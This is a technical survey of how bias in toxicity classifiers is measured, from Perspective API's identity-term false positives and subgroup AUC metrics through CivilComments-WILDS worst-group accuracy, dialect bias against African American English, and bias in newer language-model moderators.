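| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | background | subgroup | Toxic comments that mention the identity score too low, so missed abuse is likely |

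An invented set of 1,000 comments shows how a high overall AUC can hide a low BPSN AUC.

| Invented comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no mention of gay people | 880 | 0.10 |
| Toxic, no mention | 60 | 0.60 |
| Toxic, no mention | 30 | 0.90 |
| Harmless, mention gay people | 20 | 0.70 |
| Toxic, mention gay people | 10 | 0.95 |

The 100 toxic and 900 harmless comments make 90,000 pairs. The classifier misorders only the 1,200 pairs that match one of the 60 toxic comments scored 0.60 with one of the 20 harmless comments scored 0.70, so its overall AUC is 0.987. BPSN AUC compares only the 20 harmless comments that mention gay people with the 90 toxic ones that don't. Those comments make just 1,800 pairs, which include all 1,200 errors, so BPSN AUC is 0.33, worse than random scores would get. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.0.

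These measures replaced "pinned AUC", an earlier measure from Dixon and colleagues. To calculate it, they mixed equal numbers of comments from one subgroup and from the whole dataset, then computed a single AUC for the mixture. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed that pinned AUC changes with the share of toxic comments in the subgroup, even if the model stays the same. When they deleted half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay", the pinned AUC of Perspective's first model rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

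Pinned AUC is an average of four AUCs, each weighted by its share of the pairs. In the balanced test set, each has a weight of 25%. One of the four is almost the same as BPSN AUC, and deleting half of the harmless "gay" sentences cuts its weight to about 17%, so the model's main weakness counts for less. Real comments are rarely balanced, so pinned AUC would be misleading on most real datasets.

Borkan and colleagues used the new measures to compare Perspective's first model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the extra harmless text. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The first model's subgroup AUC was already 0.98 for both words, so it could distinguish "I am gay" from "I hate all gays" but scored both too high.

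The new AUCs fall only when a harmless comment outscores a toxic one, so they miss smaller shifts in score. Borkan and colleagues therefore also compared harmless sentences with each other. A harmless sentence containing "gay" outscored a random harmless sentence with another identity word about 98% of the time in the first model and about 97% of the time in the sixth. The repair had moved most of these sentences below the toxic ones, but they remained near the top of the harmless ones.

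Even the first model gave harmless sentences containing "bisexual" higher scores than other harmless sentences about 85% of the time. In the Wikipedia data, the word was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall. If Perspective's training data was similar, the word's frequency cannot explain the high scores. The model may have treated "bisexual" like "gay" and "lesbian" because the words occur in similar contexts.

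### The Civil Comments data

Real comments are more complex than template sentences, and the team found a large supply of them in Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that let readers help moderate each other's comments. The platform closed at the end of 2017 and left about two million public comments in an open archive, according to Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*. Civil Research Data (2018) dates the comments to 2015–2017.

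Jigsaw paid for further annotation, in which crowd workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The published label is the share of raters who considered the comment toxic, and researchers usually count a comment as toxic if that share is at least half. For about 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments in the dataset that Borkan and colleagues describe, workers also answered questions such as which genders or ethnicities the comment referred to. They could therefore mark a comment about same-sex marriage as mentioning gay people even if it contained none of the usual words for them.

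The team used earlier models to preselect some of these 450,000 comments so that workers would see identity mentions often. The annotated comments therefore aren't a random sample of the platform. Overall, 8.0% of comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 28.4% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. These mentions were still associated with toxicity, though less strongly than the word "gay" was on Wikipedia.

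Both Perspective models performed worse on these comments than on the templates, and their performance varied more between identities. The sixth model improved on the first for most identities in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless text, but little changed across comments of all lengths. Scores did not improve for short comments that mentioned Black or Asian people, identities for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. This supports the skewed-data explanation, since the model improved mainly where the team had corrected the skew.

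### One score for the 2019 competition

Jigsaw used the data for a public competition on the website Kaggle in 2019, which attracted more than 3,000 teams. Contestants needed a single score, so the organisers combined the overall AUC with the three group measures for nine identities. The grading code in MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning competitions for testing AI agents, gives the formula:

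$$\text{score} = \tfrac14\,\text{AUC} + \tfrac14\sum_{k=1}^{3} M(a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,9}) \qquad\qquad M(a_1,\dots,a_9) = \Big(\tfrac19\sum_{g=1}^{9} a_g^{-5}\Big)^{-1/5}$$

Here $a_{k,g}$ is the value of measure $k$ (subgroup, BPSN or BNSP AUC) for identity $g$. The power of −5 pulls each mean towards its lowest value. If a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.60 for the ninth, the ordinary mean is 0.911, but $M$ is 0.827. If the other components of the final score are all 0.95, the final score is 0.919, so a severe failure on one identity lowers it by about three points. Worst-group accuracy would penalize the same failure much more heavily.

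According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and weighted training comments by the identities they mentioned.

### One threshold for every group

A subgroup AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones within that subgroup, but the same threshold may not work for other comments. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.8 for comments that mention gay people and 0.5 for all others would produce no errors. A website that used 0.5 for every comment would flag all 20 harmless comments that mention gay people. If it used 0.8 instead, it would flag none of those 20 but miss 60 of the 90 toxic background comments.

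Separate thresholds are hard to use because the filter would first have to detect which identities each new comment mentions. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most Perspective customers chose a single threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 (*How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*).

BPSN and BNSP AUC partly address this objection because they compare scores across groups, and the low BPSN AUC in the example shows the conflict. But a perfect value only means that some threshold separates those two sets of comments, and a website may have chosen a different one. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not guarantee similar results at every threshold.

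*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. Surana trained a small language model on 160,000 of the Civil Comments, first in the standard way and then with extra weight on rare groups. The error gap in the table is the error rate on comments that mention the identity minus the error rate on comments that mention no identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

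| Identity mentioned | BPSN AUC: standard / reweighted | Error gap in points: standard / reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.764 / 0.822 | 16.7 / 22.8 |
| White | 0.780 / 0.884 | 19.9 / 21.7 |
| Muslim | 0.823 / 0.910 | 9.3 / 6.9 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.801 / 0.917 | 16.5 / 12.6 |

Reweighting improved BPSN AUC for all four identities but widened the error gap for two of them. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test set had only 146 comments that mentioned Black people and 276 that mentioned white people. The scores of harmless comments help explain the mismatch. Among harmless comments that mentioned white people, reweighting lowered the average score from 0.214 to 0.129, which improves their ranking relative to toxic comments, but it also raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. A filter set at 0.9 would remove those comments.

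Surana also tried choosing a separate threshold for each identity for the model with standard training. The error gap barely changed for comments that mentioned white people, falling from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for those that mentioned Muslims. Some harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones that mentioned the same identity, so no threshold could separate them.

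## CivilComments scored by its worst group

Worst-group accuracy, unlike AUC, reflects the mistakes a classifier makes once a threshold is set. Koh and colleagues adopted it when they added the Civil Comments data to their benchmark as CivilComments-WILDS, replacing the Kaggle competition's composite score after discussing the change with the researchers who had released the data.

The dataset has 448,000 comments. At least ten crowd workers reviewed each one, and majority votes decided whether it was toxic and which identities it mentioned. Koh and colleagues split the comments into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing, and no article has comments in both the training and test sets. To make the groups large enough to measure, they tripled the size of the original test set and merged some identities. "LGBTQ" combines five labels for gender and sexual orientation,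 and "other religions" includes mentions of Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities. They left out mental illness because too few comments mentioned it.

### Why the groups are split by label

Eight identities remained: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues split the comments mentioning each identity into toxic and non-toxic, making sixteen groups. The groups overlap, so a non-toxic comment about Muslim women belongs to two of them. Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to no group but still count towards average accuracy. Unlike for Waterbirds, the average is therefore not a weighted sum of the group accuracies.

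The split separates two kinds of mistake. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate both on comments that mention Christians and on comments that mention Black people. It might be missing toxic comments about Christians and flagging harmless ones about Black people, and the equal scores would not show the difference.

Without the split into toxic and non-toxic comments, a useless classifier can also score well. Most comments about every identity are non-toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right on 90.6% of the test comments that mention Christians and 68.5% of those that mention Black people, its lowest score for any identity. Over the sixteen groups, its worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it would get every toxic comment wrong.

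### Missed abuse first, false alarms second

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times with each method. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the test set results over the five runs.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.2 ± 0.1 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| Reweighting by label | 89.8 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
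| Group DRO by label | 90.2 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 1.8 |
| Reweighting by label and Black mention | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 1.2 |
| Group DRO by label and Black mention | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |

Koh and colleagues name toxic comments that mention other religions as the weak group, and the model caught only 57.4% of them. The 56.0% therefore reflects toxic comments that the model missed, although the history of Perspective might suggest harmless comments that it wrongly flagged. The model was less accurate on toxic comments in general. They are a minority of the data, so missing some of them adds little to the average loss.

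Reweighting by label means showing the model toxic and harmless comments equally often. It uses no information about identities, yet it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. Group DRO, which shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss, did no better when its groups were the two labels. The best result in the table is only 0.8 points above label reweighting, well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the imbalance between toxic and harmless comments, so it is weak evidence that the model had stopped misreading identity words.

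The next table shows what remained after group DRO balanced the labels. It lists the identities in descending order of their share of toxic comments in the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy on them | Toxic comments | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% |
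| LGBTQ | 27% | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 12,092 | 88.4% | 2,203 | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 2,980 | 87.4% | 520 | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 14,179 | 90.0% | 2,270 | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% |

False alarms now stand out. The model wrongly flagged 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, 27% of those that mention White people and 24% of those that mention LGBTQ people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. It also still missed toxic comments, and its lowest score in the table remains the one for toxic comments that mention Christians.

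As the toxic share falls, accuracy on harmless comments almost always rises, and accuracy on toxic comments tends to fall. A model that used identity mentions as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern, because it would flag comments about Black people more readily than comments about Christians. But the pattern could also arise if harmless comments about race were more often borderline, and these figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

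Among harmless comments, the model did worst on those that mention Black people, so Koh and colleagues tried training with four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions Black people. Accuracy improved slightly on the two groups that mention Black people but fell on some others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. Group DRO did not significantly improve worst-group accuracy, and reweighting gave a result three points lower than when the groups were defined by label alone. Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, performed about as well as the other versions. When several groups score within a few points of each other, improving one of them does little to raise the lowest score.

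### How precise is the minimum?

The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments in the test set. At 57% accuracy, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{520}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 61%. The standard deviations in the results table do not include this uncertainty, because all five runs used the same test comments. A comparison between two methods is somewhat more precise than this, since both will find many of the same comments difficult.

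Noise also biases the minimum downwards, as *Stylized Meta-Album* points out. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on all sixteen groups, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points, the expected minimum is about 66.5%. The bias shrinks if one group is far weaker than the rest, because that group will score lowest despite the noise.

The benchmark's own results fit this. The validation set is a third the size of the test set, so its group accuracies are noisier. With standard training, average accuracy was 92.3% on the validation set and 92.2% on the test set, but worst-group accuracy was 50.5% on the validation set and 56.0% on the test set. Worst-group accuracy was lower on the validation set for six of the seven methods Koh and colleagues tried. The comments in the two sets also come from different articles, which may explain part of the difference.

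Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured the bias directly in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They had Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose language model, classify about 3,600 of the benchmark's test comments, and compared the original instructions with 36 alternatives. Unlike Koh and colleagues, they assigned each comment to only one identity. Each identity had 200 toxic and 200 harmless comments, except for a few dropped because the model's answer was unreadable, and its score was the average of the model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones.

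They then resampled the test comments 4,000 times. For a typical prompt, the identity that scored lowest on the real test set also scored lowest in only 47% of the resamples, and the minimum was biased downwards by 1.3 points. The problem was smaller on MultiNLI, where one genre of text was clearly the hardest. There, the worst group stayed the same in 91% of the resamples, and the bias was only 0.1 points.

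Choosing the best of many methods has the opposite effect and biases the score upward. The best of the 36 prompts appeared to raise the minimum by 1.9 points, but if none of the prompts had been better than the original, the winner would still have gained 2.7 points on average by chance.

A model's worst-group accuracy can also rise just because it flags more or fewer comments. When Marchenko and Somov scored Gemma on groups split by label, its weakest group was harmless comments that mention Black people, at 53.0%. One new prompt raised accuracy on that group by 22 points, but accuracy on toxic comments that mention Black people fell from 82.4% to 60.8%. The average of the two barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%. Across the 36 prompts, worst-group accuracy rose almost in step with the share of comments left unflagged.

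Under standard training, DistilBERT had the opposite problem of missing too much abuse, and label reweighting probably helped partly by making it flag more comments. Low scores thus come from different kinds of mistakes in different models. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to audit classifiers for weak groups, also finds the lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people.

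### Seventy-two groups, or eight

Comments that mention two identities may be harder than comments that mention either one alone. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested this by adding a group for each combination of identity pair and label, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so the two labels add 56 groups to the original 16, for a total of 72. The paper's method resembles group DRO but needs no group labels in training. It gives extra weight to sets of examples with high losses, but only if a simple rule can pick them out. This restriction stops it from giving extra weight to scattered labelling errors.

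| Training method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| Reweighting by label | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Retraining with extra weight on the first model's errors | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Bitrate-Constrained DRO | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% |

Every method scored lower on the 72 groups than on the 16, and the ranking changed. Retraining on the first model's errors beat label reweighting by 1.7 points on the 16 groups but scored 1.4 points below it on the 72.

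Some of the drop comes from the measure itself. The 72 groups include the original 16, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall. Many of the added groups must also be small, which makes their scores noisy. Koh and colleagues left out intersections for this reason and suggested generating test sentences from templates instead. Adding groups also makes real improvements harder to detect. When Marchenko and Somov divided their MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 to zero, even though the predictions had not changed.

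A model's worst-group accuracy can look better when it is measured over fewer groups. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, reported 94.2% average accuracy and 82.6% worst-group accuracy for a new Perspective model. They compared these figures with DistilBERT's 56.0% under standard training and 70.0% under group DRO. But their 82.6% is the lowest accuracy across eight identities, with toxic and harmless comments counted together. By that measure, the program that never flags anything would score 68.5%.

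The per-group table allows a fairer comparison. When its toxic and harmless columns are combined, DistilBERT with group DRO by label is 74.5% accurate on comments that mention Black people, the identity on which it does worst. The new Perspective model then leads by about eight points, rather than the almost thirteen in the published comparison. DistilBERT with standard training, which is more accurate on average, would probably narrow the gap further. The new model may well be better on the sixteen groups too, but the 82.6% does not measure how much abuse it misses. It also had much more training data. Its pretraining corpus included about 4.6 billion messages and comments, and Lees and colleagues then trained it on 38 million labelled records before Civil Comments.

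More recent scores on the sixteen groups have stayed close to 70%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 70.0% for group DRO and 70.1% for last-layer retraining, the method that worked well on Waterbirds. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text for misleading features, uses them to form groups, and also retrains the last layer. It raised BERT from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa, a similar model, from 55.7% to 72.1%. The highest of these scores is about two points above the best result of Koh and colleagues, a difference of roughly one standard error for the smallest group.

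Some papers use an easier-to-measure version with only four groups, formed by combining the two labels with one yes-or-no attribute. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports results on both versions, but scores on the two are not comparable.

### The possibility that the comments are hard

The ceiling near 70% may exist because the labels in some groups are hard for any classifier to predict. Koh and colleagues raise this possibility, since annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities.

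A group with many borderline comments would have a low score even with a perfect model and no bias in the training mixture, because the labels would depend partly on which raters judged the comments. Suppose that 45% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. If ten raters judge it and the label is "toxic" whenever at least half of them say so, it will be labeled toxic about 50% of the time, and no classifier can be expected to predict that label correctly more than about half the time. If only 30% of potential raters would call it toxic, the chance of a "toxic" label falls to 15%.

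A test-to-test comparison could measure this limit, but Koh and colleagues did not have enough data for one. Fewer than 11,000 training comments, less than 4% of the set, mention Black people, which the team judged too few to train an accurate classifier. The original data contain about 1.5 million further comments with toxicity labels but no identity labels. If someone inferred which identities these mention, even 4% of them would be only 60,000 comments, far short of the 269,038 needed to match the original training set.

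Koh and colleagues changed only the mixture of labels in the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, so the original mixture caused much of the failure. This result does not establish how much of the remaining gap comes from misleading identity words, how much from the scarcity of some groups and how much from the comments themselves.

### Leaving doubtful comments to people

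A website can let a classifier act on its confident predictions and send the rest to human moderators, which should help most with borderline comments. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether this also helps the worst group.

They measured a model's confidence by how far its predicted probability was from one half. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer, the confidence is

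$$c = \tfrac12 \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The confidence $c$ is zero when the model is completely unsure, and the classifier abstains whenever $c$ falls below a threshold. To analyse the effect of abstaining, Jones and colleagues defined each comment's margin as $c$ if the answer is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the comments with margins close to zero, so accuracy on the rest depends on the ratio of confident right answers to confident wrong ones.

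They prove that, for many symmetric, bell-shaped distributions of margins, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. The table illustrates this with invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below one.

| Accuracy on all comments | Share still classified | Accuracy on those |
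|---|---|---|
| 92% | 67% | 98.8% |
| 57% | 32% | 63% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstaining removes most of the errors in the strong group. In the group that starts at 57% accuracy, the model abstains on two-thirds of the comments and still misclassifies more than a third of the rest.

Jones and colleagues trained BERT on CivilComments in the standard way and divided the comments into four groups by label and whether they mentioned Christianity. As the model abstained more, its average accuracy improved, but its worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. They also compared it with a hypothetical classifier that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but abstained without regard to group. The real model did substantially worse on its worst group because too many of its errors there had high confidence. Sending low-confidence comments to moderators would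 therefore miss those errors.

When Jones and colleagues trained the model with group DRO, its accuracy started out more similar across the four groups, and its worst-group accuracy rose consistently as it abstained more.

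## Dialect, annotators and the language models that now moderate comments

The toxicity classifiers described so far misjudged comments that mention certain groups, but classifiers also make mistakes that depend on who wrote the comment. "I saw his ass yesterday" is a harmless way to say "I saw him yesterday" in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%. Neither sentence mentions a group, so Jigsaw's earlier repair, adding harmless text that contains identity words, would probably not have helped.

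### How annotators labelled the dialect

Tweets aren't labeled with their author's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it from the words. They used an existing model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. For each tweet, the model gives the probabilities that the text is in AAE and that it is in "White-aligned" English.

They applied it to two public datasets labelled by crowd workers. In the first, which had about 25,000 tweets, the probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the second, which had about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. Removing all the tweets that contained a given word hardly changed these correlations, whichever word was chosen, so no single word explains them.

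The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors by dialect. The last column shows the share of tweets not labeled "offensive" (or "abusive" in the second dataset) that the classifier wrongly labeled that way.

| Dataset and dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First dataset, White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
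| Second dataset, AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Second dataset, White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones, yet it called 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive. This is possible only because the test set contained very few non-offensive AAE tweets. The classifier got 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so the non-offensive ones can make up at most 5.7/46.3, or 12%, of the total. Annotators must therefore have labelled at least 88% of the AAE test tweets as offensive. This is partly because the dataset's creators found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, and 77% of the whole dataset was labelled "offensive".

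On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. The gap was smaller when users had reported their own race, with averages of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for White users. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so treating the gaps as bias requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

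### What changed when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues next asked new crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the text with the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" about AAE tweets.

| Question | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
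| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only condition are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The effect is large for such a small addition, but workers also read in the instructions that certain words are usually harmless in AAE, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from that of being told how to judge it. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The results show that labels depend on information the original annotators didn't have, but not which labels are right.

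### A good score against biased labels

Worst-group accuracy is calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 comments in African American English, and speakers of the dialect would call 300 of them toxic and 700 harmless. Annotators who don't know the dialect well agree about the 300 but also mark 350 of the harmless comments as toxic.

One classifier learns the annotators' habits and matches their labels 95% of the time in both classes. Another agrees perfectly with the speakers.

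| Invented classifier | Accuracy by annotators' labels: harmless / toxic | Accuracy by speakers' judgement: harmless / toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the annotators | 95% / 95% | 50% / 95% |
| Follows the speakers | 100% / 46% | 100% / 100% |

Measured against the annotators' labels, the first classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 95% and the second has 46%. A team that chose by this measure would pick the first, which flags half of the harmless comments. Group DRO would make matters worse, because where the speakers disagree with the labels, it would train the classifier to match the labels.

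Splitting groups by label still helps, as it revealed the 46.3% error rate that overall accuracy on AAE tweets had hidden. But that rate covers only tweets that annotators labelled non-offensive, so it leaves out any harmless tweets they wrongly labelled offensive. The sixteen groups of CivilComments-WILDS are also limited because they record whom a comment mentions but not its author's dialect.

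### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help customers migrate. The company says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

The closure also affects researchers, who had come to use Perspective as a measuring instrument. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it as a baseline for other systems in 83 papers, to evaluate language models in 61, to measure online discourse in 50, and to filter training data for language models in 29. The remaining 18 papers were critiques.

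Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving each version a number researchers could cite. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. A newer language model could therefore have looked safer than an older one only because Perspective had changed between the two tests.

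Outsiders could measure Perspective's bias against AAE but could not identify its cause. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or exactly how they worked, so Hartmann and colleagues see no way to tell whether the bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text.

The paper also describes a circular use of Perspective, in which some developers removed flagged text from their training data and then scored the resulting language model with the same tool. If the filter removes too much AAE, the dialect becomes rarer in the training data, and a Perspective score can't reveal the loss. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much this has harmed any particular model.

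The team released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to allow later comparisons. They found no existing replacement with both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures.

### Language models and identity mentions

Platforms are turning to language models for moderation. Some use guard models, which developers train to flag harmful text, and others give a general-purpose model a written policy to apply. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, and found that what counts as hate speech depends on which system a platform picks.

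Early guard models and moderation services still wrongly flagged texts about some identities disproportionately often. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues tested five systems on more than 540,000 short texts, mostly online comments. For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, they divided the false-positive rate for each identity by the overall false-positive rate, so a ratio of 1 means no disparity. OpenAI's service had its highest ratio, 2.19, on texts about non-Christian religions. Meta's Llama Guard and Claude with a moderation prompt had their highest ratios, 2.33 and 1.97 respectively, on texts about white people.

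Perspective's highest ratio was 1.58, for texts about LGBT people. Perspective returns scores rather than flags, so this is a ratio of median scores and doesn't prove that Perspective was fairer.

OpenAI had trained its service on template sentences much like the ones Dixon and colleagues used to test Perspective. On those older templates, the service's ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine identities but 3.59 for LGBT people. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, also found that commercial services often relied on identity words. They sent five million queries to five services and reported that all five missed hate expressed in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

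By September 2026, false alarms over plain identity mentions had become less of a problem, at least in short test sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on 325 hateful and 96 harmless templates, each filled in with seven groups. For each group $g$, they calculated the excess error

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \tfrac16\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big)$$

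where $T$ is the set of hateful or harmless templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 if it doesn't. As in the template tests of Perspective, only the identity varies.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95% on the full test suite. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences differed only in the identity they mentioned, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

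The clearer gap was in hateful statements that the models failed to flag. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce either gap, and it made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition leaves out.

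Older classifiers had the same weakness with hate against women in 2021. The newer models raise fewer false alarms, but some still miss abuse. The evidence is limited because all four models come from Chinese developers and may have seen the test suite in training, as it has been public for years.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur combines the problems of mention and authorship, because the word refers to a group and its meaning depends on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation models, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, which avoids some of the label bias in the older Twitter data.

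The systems agreed poorly with the majority judgement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the n-word, at or below zero for nearly every system. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included detailed definitions.

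WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so this test was unusually hard for it. The comparison also favoured the human annotators, who were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, information that WildGuard did not have.

Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart, although the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts.

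Most of these models were old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. Even with a more capable model, a short post often wouldn't reveal who wrote it.

### Dialect without an identity word

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models gave more guarded answers to users who stated their identity, as in "I am Black", than to users who signalled the same identity through dialect. Training a model to be careful around identity words may therefore do little for people who write in a group's dialect without naming the group.

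Preference training can introduce a bias of its own. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and are meant to reflect human preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English (AAE) than on mainstream White English, and often gave AAE texts lower scores.

The most direct recent test of moderation uses prompts for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, then ran three safety filters on the originals and the rewrites. The table shows how many prompts each filter flagged in standard English and in AAE.

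| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged: standard / AAE | Harmless prompts flagged: standard / AAE |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T (2022) | 71.6% / 88.1% | 15.6% / 32.4% |
| LatentGuard (2024) | 37.3% / 52.4% | 3.8% / 8.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.0% / 26.9% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

The two older filters flagged more prompts in AAE, both harmless and harmful, and NSFW-T's false alarms doubled. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in either dialect, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones in AAE. To check whether NSFW-T was just reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers added typos to the standard prompts until they had changed as much as the AAE versions, by a measure of text similarity. Its false-alarm rate barely changed.

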